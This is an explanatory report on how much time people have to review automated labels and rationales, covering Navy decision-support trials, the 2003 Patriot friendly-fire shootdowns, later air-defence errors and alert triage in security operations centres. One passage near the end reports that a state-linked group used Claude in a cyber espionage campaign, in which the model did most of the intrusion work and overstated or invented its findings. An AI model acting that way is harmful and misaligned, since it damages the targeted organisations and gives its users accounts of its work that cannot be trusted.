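The assumptions were the most useful part of the list for checking the software's label. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, calling an aircraft a threat may require assuming that it is carrying a weapon. A captain who sees this assumption can send a friendly aircraft to look. Reading the rest of the list is a weaker check, because the software used the same data to produce the label.

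### What captains thought of an earlier version

The Navy's researchers already had a tool that worked similarly. *Explanation-based decision support in real time situations* (Hair, Pickslay and Chow, 1992) introduced SABER, a program that constructed and evaluated alternative explanations for uncertain data. For *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995), Rummel interviewed seven captains and nine tactical action officers about a draft display that included a SABER window.

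The sample screen compared three explanations for one aircraft's behavior: attack, harassment and an emergency on board. The evidence for an attack included a hostile take-off site and no response to warnings. To accept that explanation, the officer had to assume that the aircraft's fire-control radar had failed, since it was not transmitting. To accept an emergency, the officer had to assume that the IFF, radio and navigation equipment had all failed. The three lists and their assumptions come to about 50 words, so an average reader would need about 12 seconds to read them once, without comparing them or checking anything.

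One captain objected that officers needed time to use the window and that, if they had time, they would not need it. Three others would have consulted it about a slow helicopter, but two of them said that for a fast inbound aircraft they would go to the alerts and the list of responses. Another officer wanted to use it to brief the captain, and one wanted it for background in the first 45 minutes of a watch. On average, the officers rated the window useful, though less so than most of the other windows.

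The captain's objection is too strong, because an officer with a minute to spare may still overlook the one assumption that makes an attack implausible. But the objection fits the fast aircraft well, and the officers themselves mostly planned to use the window when they had a long time to review.

Rummel also asked whether the software should shorten the lists by hiding evidence common to all three explanations, such as "descending". If a fact is equally likely under each explanation, it doesn't change the odds between them, so hiding it saves time without losing evidence that would help an officer choose. But nine of the eleven officers who compared the versions preferred the full list, although with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. They wanted to be able to check what the software had considered. Some also pointed out that the same word can describe different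 behaviour, since an attacker accelerates differently from an aircraft in distress.

Graphics also had dangers. One captain called the matrix of coloured squares "more usable and more dangerous", because pilots do not always fly within the expected limits and the matrix might rule out the right answer. Another had tried something similar in training and found that "good guys could be shot" if the user followed it blindly. Officers may be more likely to rely too heavily on a pattern they can take in at once than on a list that takes effort to read.

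### The experiment with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the display in a simulated combat information centre in San Diego. Eight expert teams each completed four peacekeeping scenarios, two with their usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. Each scenario included many contacts in a short time, and a significant number were ambiguous.

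At set points in the scenario, the researchers asked each captain and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. The difference had disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were by then obvious on any display. The early gain is still valuable because a captain who notices a contact sooner has more time for review and more possible responses.

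Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or point missile-control radar at more of them. Some of the experts argued that a commander with a clear picture may see no need for such provocative steps. This is plausible, but the scoring treated warnings as actions that the rules of engagement required, so the researchers could also have counted an increase as an improvement. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence for or against the prototype.

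The pattern of conversation is better evidence that the officers used what was on the screen. Teams with the prototype talked less, mainly because they exchanged less basic sensor data. About a fifth of all messages were requests for clarification or replies to them. With the prototype, fewer of these concerned speed, altitude, radio and radar signals, or an aircraft's identity. Clarifications about where a track was on the map or how it had responded to a warning, which the prototype did not show, were as common with it as without it. If the teams had simply tried harder with a new device, all kinds of clarification should have become rarer.

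The study tested only eight teams, however, and they had little practice with the prototype, an early version whose display was not linked to the main map. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Officers may have found critical contacts earlier because the priority list ranked them, or because the graphs were easier to read, without using the software's reasons at all.

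### How the reasons fared

Once a minute, observers noted whether each officer was attending to the prototype and, where they could tell, to which part. The officers were doing so in 66 percent of the samples. They mostly looked at the three modules in the upper half and spent less time on Basis for Assessment. On average, they rated the whole display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, and they gave high marks to the modules that supported quick decisions. They found the mainly textual modules harder to use, especially the list of alerts.

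Even so, the officers said that Basis for Assessment gave them important information that their existing systems did not readily provide. They rated it a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

The panel may have been useful despite its low share of attention. If one contact in ten is ambiguous, officers should seldom need a panel that helps only with that contact. Its place in the lower half of the screen may also have reduced its use. A fairer test would have checked whether officers judged ambiguous contacts more accurately when they opened the panel. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the panel makes mistaken engagements less likely, but they based this on the officers' ratings and did not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft teams wrongly attacked with and without it.

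### Later tests and the route to the fleet

The revised display, DSS-2, did not immediately prove easier to use. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow (1998) set targets of 90 percent successful task completion and an average rating of at least "somewhat easy". DSS-2 missed both, although users were satisfied with it and enjoyed using it. Schmorrow asked users to rate six components, which did not include Basis for Assessment.

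The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. In June 1999, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Half the teams had taken part by then, and the analysis was still under way. Because the main comparison varied the display and the training together, it could not separate their effects. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, which offered a partial way to do so.

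Teams trained with the display during a scenario and again afterward, when instructors replayed the scenario, paused it at a critical moment and discussed the decision with them. One recurring problem was a rule that an approaching aircraft must have left its own country's airspace before the crew could warn it. In the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft could often fire before leaving that airspace. While the replay was paused, a team could spend several minutes planning for a situation in which they would have only seconds to respond at sea.

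In 2002, Liebhaber and Feher wrote in *Air Threat Assessment* that the earlier programme had barely studied the threat concepts behind Basis for Assessment, and that experienced personnel thought its method of ranking threats too simple. Their group had therefore examined how officers with experience at sea rated aircraft. The officers first guessed the type of aircraft, then usually checked six cues: origin, IFF code, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial air route, and radar emissions. They checked other cues only if one of the six was unexpected.

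The researchers found no sign that officers switched to another guess when the data conflicted with their first one. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, the officers explained the data in a way that fit their original guess. Building a story can therefore lead officers to keep a mistaken guess as well as help them notice the mistake. A list of assumptions might help by showing what officers have to assume each time they explain away conflicting data, but this research did not test that.

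Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm based on these habits. Its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers, so the two sets of ratings shared about half of their variation (0.708² ≈ 0.50). The comparison measured agreement with officers, not accuracy. If the officers tended to misread a certain kind of airliner, an algorithm that imitated them well would make the same mistake, and its list of reasons would look familiar and convincing.

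They also proposed a new version of the evidence panel. Bars on the left would show how much each fact raised the threat rating, and bars on the right how much each fact lowered it. The raw values would appear between them, with the six main cues highlighted. The overall rating would be high, medium or low rather than a number, because air-defence officers thought a number suggested more precision than such a judgment could have. An officer could see the strongest reason at a glance and read the rest if time allowed.

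The Navy planned to move parts of the TADMUS display into the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a new console meant for smaller crews, and to test DSS-2 aboard a ship in 1999. But in 2002 the new evidence panel was still a proposal that needed usability testing. Air-defence teams at sea kept their lists of suspicious contacts by hand, on a status board or on paper.

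## 2003: the Patriot friendly-fire deaths and later air defence errors

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and missile launchers, has a mode in which it fires unless someone stops it. On the Vincennes, by contrast, Captain Rogers had to turn a key before a missile could launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the operators were looking at a track that their equipment had labelled as an incoming missile.

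### Semi-automatic and automatic

Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object mainly by how it flies. In semi-automatic mode, an operator is in the loop and must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the operator is only on the loop, supervising launches that don't need authorisation. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode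 gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its practice in 1991 because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, with operators monitoring it. Patriot's two modes are roughly one step apart on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which they reproduce.

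### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the second of two Tornados. The best public account of what followed is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

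The battery then sent an encrypted (Mode 4) IFF query and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard.

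The battery had almost no contact with other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board criticised the crew's training, which taught them to fire early and trust the system but spent little time on recognising false alarms.

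Other people had the information the crew lacked. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that air traffic control had cleared the Tornado to land and that the IFF on the other aircraft in the pair was working. A crew with the full air picture could have seen that the supposed missile was following an aircraft identified as friendly along a published route to an airfield.

### One minute or ten seconds

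According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". The board that reached this figure had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds, and FlightGlobal gives less than a minute.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a much shorter figure, stating that the operator had less than ten seconds "from detection to kinetic contact" (impact). It uses this to support a proposed five-second minimum for human decisions. Viteznik's article for ARI repeats the claim. The policy paper cites *Patriot Wars*, but the web version of that work does not contain the figure.

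The closest match to the policy paper's figure is in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley writes that decision times against ballistic missiles are very short, and gives "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado. He cites no source, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. His figure also covers only the decision, but the policy paper applies it to everything from detection to impact.

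The aircraft's altitude rules out that longer interval of ten seconds. The Times reports that the Tornado started descending from 23,000 feet, so it had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile hit. According to the board, it met the missile criteria as it began its descent. Losing 5,000 feet in ten seconds would require a vertical speed of 500 feet a second, or about 300 knots. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact, again without a source. That would require a descent of about 1,700 feet a minute, which is ordinary for a jet coming in to land.

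The best-supported figure for the decision is therefore one minute, which could be part of a three-minute total. Hawley's team had read documents from the classified Army inquiry, so his figure of ten seconds may describe a shorter step, such as the time after a final prompt, but he doesn't identify one.

The wrong label misled the crew and also cut the time they had to review it, because they had to act before the supposed missile arrived. The Times put the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", but an aircraft would have to fly at 960 miles an hour to cover that distance in a minute. A missile might fly that fast, but this is faster than sound and much too fast for a jet about to land. Had the crew known it was a returning Tornado, they would have had no reason to hurry. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified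 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars created a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the director's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.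 Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

The standby rule was supposed to give a person time to reconsider, but the order that would have begun that pause set off the launch. Nobody had to approve the engagement itself, so the director had no review time in which to read a rationale.

Central Command's summary differs from this account. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it as one. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered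 two missiles to be launched.

The two versions of the order are fairly easy to reconcile. Hawley writes that bringing the launchers to ready was tantamount to an order to engage, and a short summary could easily have described it as one. The accounts disagree more seriously about whether the track came from interference or from White's aircraft. In either case, the operators gave the second report too much weight. Two batteries with the same radar and software, covering the same airspace, can make the same error. Their agreement would have been strong evidence only if whatever misled one was unlikely to mislead the other.

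Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, and the board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

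It also found that Patriot's software, displays and procedures were poorly suited to this war. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to during a heavy missile attack. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The some 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause a death eventually.

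The arithmetic is striking. Two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,500, or 0.005 percent. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, and two of those were fratricides, which is 18 percent. The difference comes from how few enemy missiles there were. If Patriot had made the same two mistakes during heavier attacks, the share would have been much lower:

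| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft hit | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

How far an operator should trust the same software can therefore change from one war to the next. In the 2003 war, according to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems. If so, every alarm for one was false, although the crew could not have known that on 23 March.

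The rate of 1 in 20,500 also counts only aircraft that Patriot hit. It leaves out wrong labels that crews noticed or had no chance to act on, and such labels did occur. Riggs (2004), a reporter for CBS-11 who had been embedded with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and better links between air defence systems. The board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

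### Vigilance and expertise

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that crews trusted the automation absolutely and were not taking in what their displays showed.

Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley concluded that these habits resulted from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached operator training. After the 1991 war, Patriot units adopted the principle of "Reacting quickly, engaging early,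 and trusting the system without question", and the crews in 2003 acted as the Army had taught them to.

Monitoring is hard because people cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what is going on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado therefore had one minute both to catch up and to decide. A crew that had been following the aircraft since it entered Kuwaiti airspace could have used most of that minute to check the system's label.

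Expertise affects how well operators use the time they have. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An expert might have known that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile, and that Mode 4 often failed. An operator who knew only the drill would see no Mode 4 reply and move to the next step. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

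Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A warrant officer who worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This strongly supports his general argument, but it is weaker evidence about any single cause, because many conditions changed together and his team did not test them separately. More direct evidence came in 2006, when Hawley saw similar fratricides and many of the same human errors during trials of software meant to fix the problems of 2003. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of skill.

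### Explaining a label and checking it

A fuller machine rationale would probably not have saved the Tornado. Built from the computer's own inputs, it might have read: "Anti-radiation missile closing on this battery. Speed and descent match. No Mode 4 reply." An average reader needs about four seconds for those 14 words, so the crew would have had 56 seconds left, but nothing to check the conclusion against. Reading the rationale would have made them more confident, because everything except the conclusion would have been true.

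A list of missing evidence, like the one in the Navy's Basis for Assessment panel, would have been more useful. It could have included "Mode 1 not checked, no codes loaded" and "criteria cover all known missile types". Either line could have raised a doubt in a few seconds, but the crew would still have needed another source to settle it.

If Hawley's account is right, a rationale in the F/A-18 case would have misled the operators by giving the speed and predicted impact point of a missile that did not exist. If the second battery had displayed its reasons too, they would probably have agreed with the first battery's, giving the operators another detailed argument based on the same mistake.

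Neither rationale would have verified the label it explained. The operators needed a separate source for that, such as a radar aircraft's picture or air traffic control's record of which aircraft were about to land. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, found that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. Its safety requirements include another way to identify aircraft when the main one breaks down. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, but it exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

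The IFF query did not depend on the Tornado's flight path, but silence was weak evidence of a missile because friendly aircraft sometimes failed to answer too. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer and missiles never answer, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 20. Starting from odds of 1 to 4,000, as the ratio of missiles to friendly flights suggests, that raises them to only 1 to 200. Almost all the evidence that the Tornado was a missile therefore came from its flight path, which the computer was judging by overly broad criteria.

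A minute might have given the crew just enough time to ask headquarters about the track, but ten seconds would have been too short. A 20-word question and a ten-word answer, spoken at the usual speed of reading aloud and each repeated by the neighbouring battery, would have taken about 20 seconds. That would have left someone at headquarters up to 40 seconds to find the track. A crew with only ten seconds would have needed the evidence on the screen already, through a data link or loaded codes.

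### What the changes cost in time

Putting launchers on standby added the time needed to return one to ready, but gave the tactical director no extra time to review the F/A-18 track. The Army later replaced the practice with a feature called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that the feature blocks automatic launches until an operator explicitly approves the engagement. Approval may take only a second or two. The greater danger is that an operator hesitates and the system lets a real missile through.

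The Air Force made the most drastic change after the second shootdown, when it withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the specific engagement. The controller had a wider view of the air traffic and so could provide the independent check that the Tornado crew had lacked. But Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can request and receive approval, and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot down, so the rule was never tested against one during the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

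Instructors now teach trainees that the system can be wrong and show them how to query its classifications. Each query takes some of the review time, and it verifies the classification only if the answer draws on a separate source. Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training to cover this skill, and that crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2011 he quoted the Pentagon's director of testing, who had concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

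The Army also tested a new coordination centre at battalion level, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. A larger team can compare more sources, but its members need time to talk to each other. Hawley wrote that the centre would have to be shown both to improve decisions and to make them in time.

Several of the British recommendations would have taken none of the operators' review time. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a ground authority after take-off, and the cockpit warning to work in every type of failure. Either measure could have alerted Main and Williams to the fault hours before they approached the battery. Narrower missile criteria would also have been set before any engagement, but the system might then have missed a weapon that intelligence had overlooked.

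Hawley wanted crews who knew when to trust the automation, which takes years of practice with difficult cases. He did not want operators to approve every shot, because he thought that in a mass missile attack, people who supervised the system too closely could be overwhelmed and let missiles through.

### Flight 752 and the USS Gettysburg

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing US troops, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Revolutionary Guard commander responsible for the unit, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors for confirmation, and had ten seconds to decide. The ten-second figure came from the Revolutionary Guard itself, which had an interest in making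 the available time seem short.

Iranian investigators later found that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. Flight 752 was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching Tehran. Any rationale based on those bearings would have repeated the error, but civil air traffic control knew where the aircraft was. Iran had also left its airspace open to airliners while its air defences were expecting an attack. Closing the airspace for the night would have removed the risk to the flight without requiring any operator to decide faster.

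On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Central Command did not say in that statement how long the ship's crew had to decide. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship missiles and had also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped.

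The Gettysburg carried Aegis, like the Vincennes, but its mistake more closely resembled the Tornado case. A returning aircraft descends towards its own side's defences, much as an attacking missile does. Its own side also knows roughly when and where to expect it, which is why the Defense Science Board had recommended safe return corridors in 2005. Operators can learn where a corridor is before their watch begins, so when a track appears inside it, they immediately have a reason to doubt a missile label.

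## Since 2016: cyber operations faster than people can read

On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems attacked and defended software for almost ten hours while their builders watched. The rules of the final forbade any manual input, Gizmodo Australia reported. More than 100 teams had entered the contest, according to DARPA.

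Each system had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies and look for weaknesses in its opponents' copies. The machines had seconds for work that usually takes months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mayhem the Hacker-Bot Wins $2M DARPA Challenge*. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, scored highest. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the event proof that "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible".

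The explanations given during the final were for the audience. Commentators described the contest as it appeared on giant monitors, and falling behind didn't matter because spectators had no decisions to make. The organisers also ran everything on an isolated network, where a bad patch could not shut down a bank or a hospital. Organisations that defend real networks have to consider that risk, and most still employ people to judge what the software finds.

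### The intruder's pace and the analyst's queue

In security operations centres, software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, and an analyst decides whether it is an attack. The analyst's deadline depends on breakout time, the time intruders take to move from the first computer they compromise to others on the network.

CrowdStrike put the average breakout time at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. CyberScoop reports that the fastest case fell from 51 seconds to 27. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes in 2025 and a minimum of four. Both companies sell protection against intruders, so they benefit when attacks seem fast. The averages are a better guide than the fastest cases, because the companies' averages are close while their fastest cases differ by a factor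 of nearly nine.

An average intruder takes 29 minutes to spread. If detection takes two minutes and blocking the intruder takes one, an analyst has 26 minutes for review. If the alert waits 25 minutes behind others, only one minute is left. An intruder who spreads in 27 seconds would do so before being detected, even if no other alerts were waiting.

Estimates of how many alerts analysts receive each day vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) cites about 100 for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, but also mentions reports of more than 10,000. *SherAgent* (2026) describes one centre that received thousands of alerts a day in December 2025, with hundreds still needing human review after filtering. In a sample of 596, more than half were the first of their kind, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with.

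Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which analysts ignore 62 percent. With one analyst on duty around the clock, the time for each alert is

86,400 seconds / 3,832 alerts ≈ 22.5 seconds

An average reader could read about 89 words in that time, but could not also check anything. Ignoring 62 percent of the alerts would leave 59 seconds for each of the rest.

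Casoria and colleagues model a centre where screening software reduces 1,000 daily alerts to 208. They allow 10, 30 or 60 minutes for each, depending on severity, which adds up to about 69 hours of work a day. Three analysts on duty at all times could just about handle this. The researchers estimated these times from their own experience rather than measuring them, and senior practitioners reviewed the estimates.

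A security centre can shorten its queue of alerts by hiring analysts or changing the rules that trigger them. As many as 80 percent of alerts can be false because of badly configured rules and poor models, according to *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025). Stricter rules produce fewer alerts but may miss attacks. If a centre does neither, its analysts find their own ways to cope. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) that analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the software's severity scores, which leaves gaps for skilled attackers.

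### Acting first and explaining afterwards

When an intruder can spread faster than anyone can respond, the defender can let software act alone. Defenders commonly limit the danger by automating only actions that people can easily undo. The software may cut a laptop off from the network immediately and show its reasons afterwards to an analyst, who can reconnect the laptop, but it needs approval to erase the laptop or shut down a main server. A Patriot crew has no similar way to undo an interceptor's hit on an aircraft.

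Each organisation decides which actions the software takes on its own and which it only recommends. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, the software has already opened a suspicious email attachment in a sealed test environment by the time the analyst sees the alert, but it only recommends isolating the employee's computer.

An explanation that arrives after the action can still be useful, because the analyst needs it to decide whether to reconnect the computer. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) adds that defenders need to know how an intruder got in so that they can block the same route and repair the flaw.

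Whether to act before review depends on the costs of both mistakes. Acting first is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability that the alert is real, D is the damage an intruder would do while the defender waited for a review, and B is the harm a needless action would do until someone reversed it.

The probability that a flagged alert is a real attack is often very low. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Suppose a program there recognises 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will almost certainly flag the one real attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless alerts, so each flagged alert has only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

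Even so, automatic action can be worthwhile. The costs in this example are invented:

| Computer | Damage from waiting (D) | Cost of needless isolation (B) | p × D | (1 − p) × B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $20,000 | $50 | $200 | about $50 | Isolate first |
| Hospital records server | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200 | $99,000 | Review first |

The software is wrong 99 percent of the time in both rows. Isolating the laptop first still makes sense because a mistake there does little harm. Isolating the server first would not be justified even if the software were right 80 percent of the time, because the break-even probability, B / (B + D), is 83 percent.

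Reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. Staff can reconnect the server in a minute, but patients will still have had their treatment delayed for hours. The harm from a mistake also grows until someone notices it. A hundred needless isolations a day, at ten minutes each, would take almost 17 hours of analysts' time, so a centre with a long queue may leave employees without computers for much of the day. An attacker who understood the rules could also trigger false alarms on purpose to make the defence disconnect its own machines.

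Casoria and colleagues leave containment and recovery out of their cost model because the effort differs so much between sites and can last for weeks. Each organisation therefore has to estimate B for its own computers, preferably before an attack.

### Approving an attack

Attackers usually choose when to begin. They can prepare for weeks and then carry out the decisive steps in moments, so a commander has time to read a long rationale before the launch but not during it.

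*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic, gives an unusually detailed account of how little time attackers may spend reviewing an AI's work. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second.

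People chose the targets and approved the main transitions from scouting a network to attacking it, from stealing passwords to using them, and from finding data to taking it. Breached.Company quotes Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours before an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and the review took 5 to 20 minutes.

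At an average reading speed, a person can read about 480 to 2,400 words in two to ten minutes. That is enough time to read a summary, but not to check several hours of work. The summaries were also unreliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. According to Anthropic, the group had to validate all the claimed results, which made the operation less effective.

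The operators risked discovery if they took too long, but the process already lasted hours, so they could probably have spent another half hour on review. They therefore seem more likely to have kept reviews short to save effort than because the technology required it. This inference is tentative because Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and the operators may have checked results elsewhere.

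A military unit would have more to review than a spying group, including whether an attack could spread to civilian networks.

### Do explanations help analysts?

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24. When sorting new alerts, the analysts wanted a short reason, such as a known malicious web address, and a recommended next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." The analysts wanted more detail later, for investigations and reports. They were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

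In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. One kind gave written reasons in two or three sentences. The "what if" kind described a change that would have altered the recommendation, and the combined kind showed a confidence bar with written reasons available at a click.

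| Explanation | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

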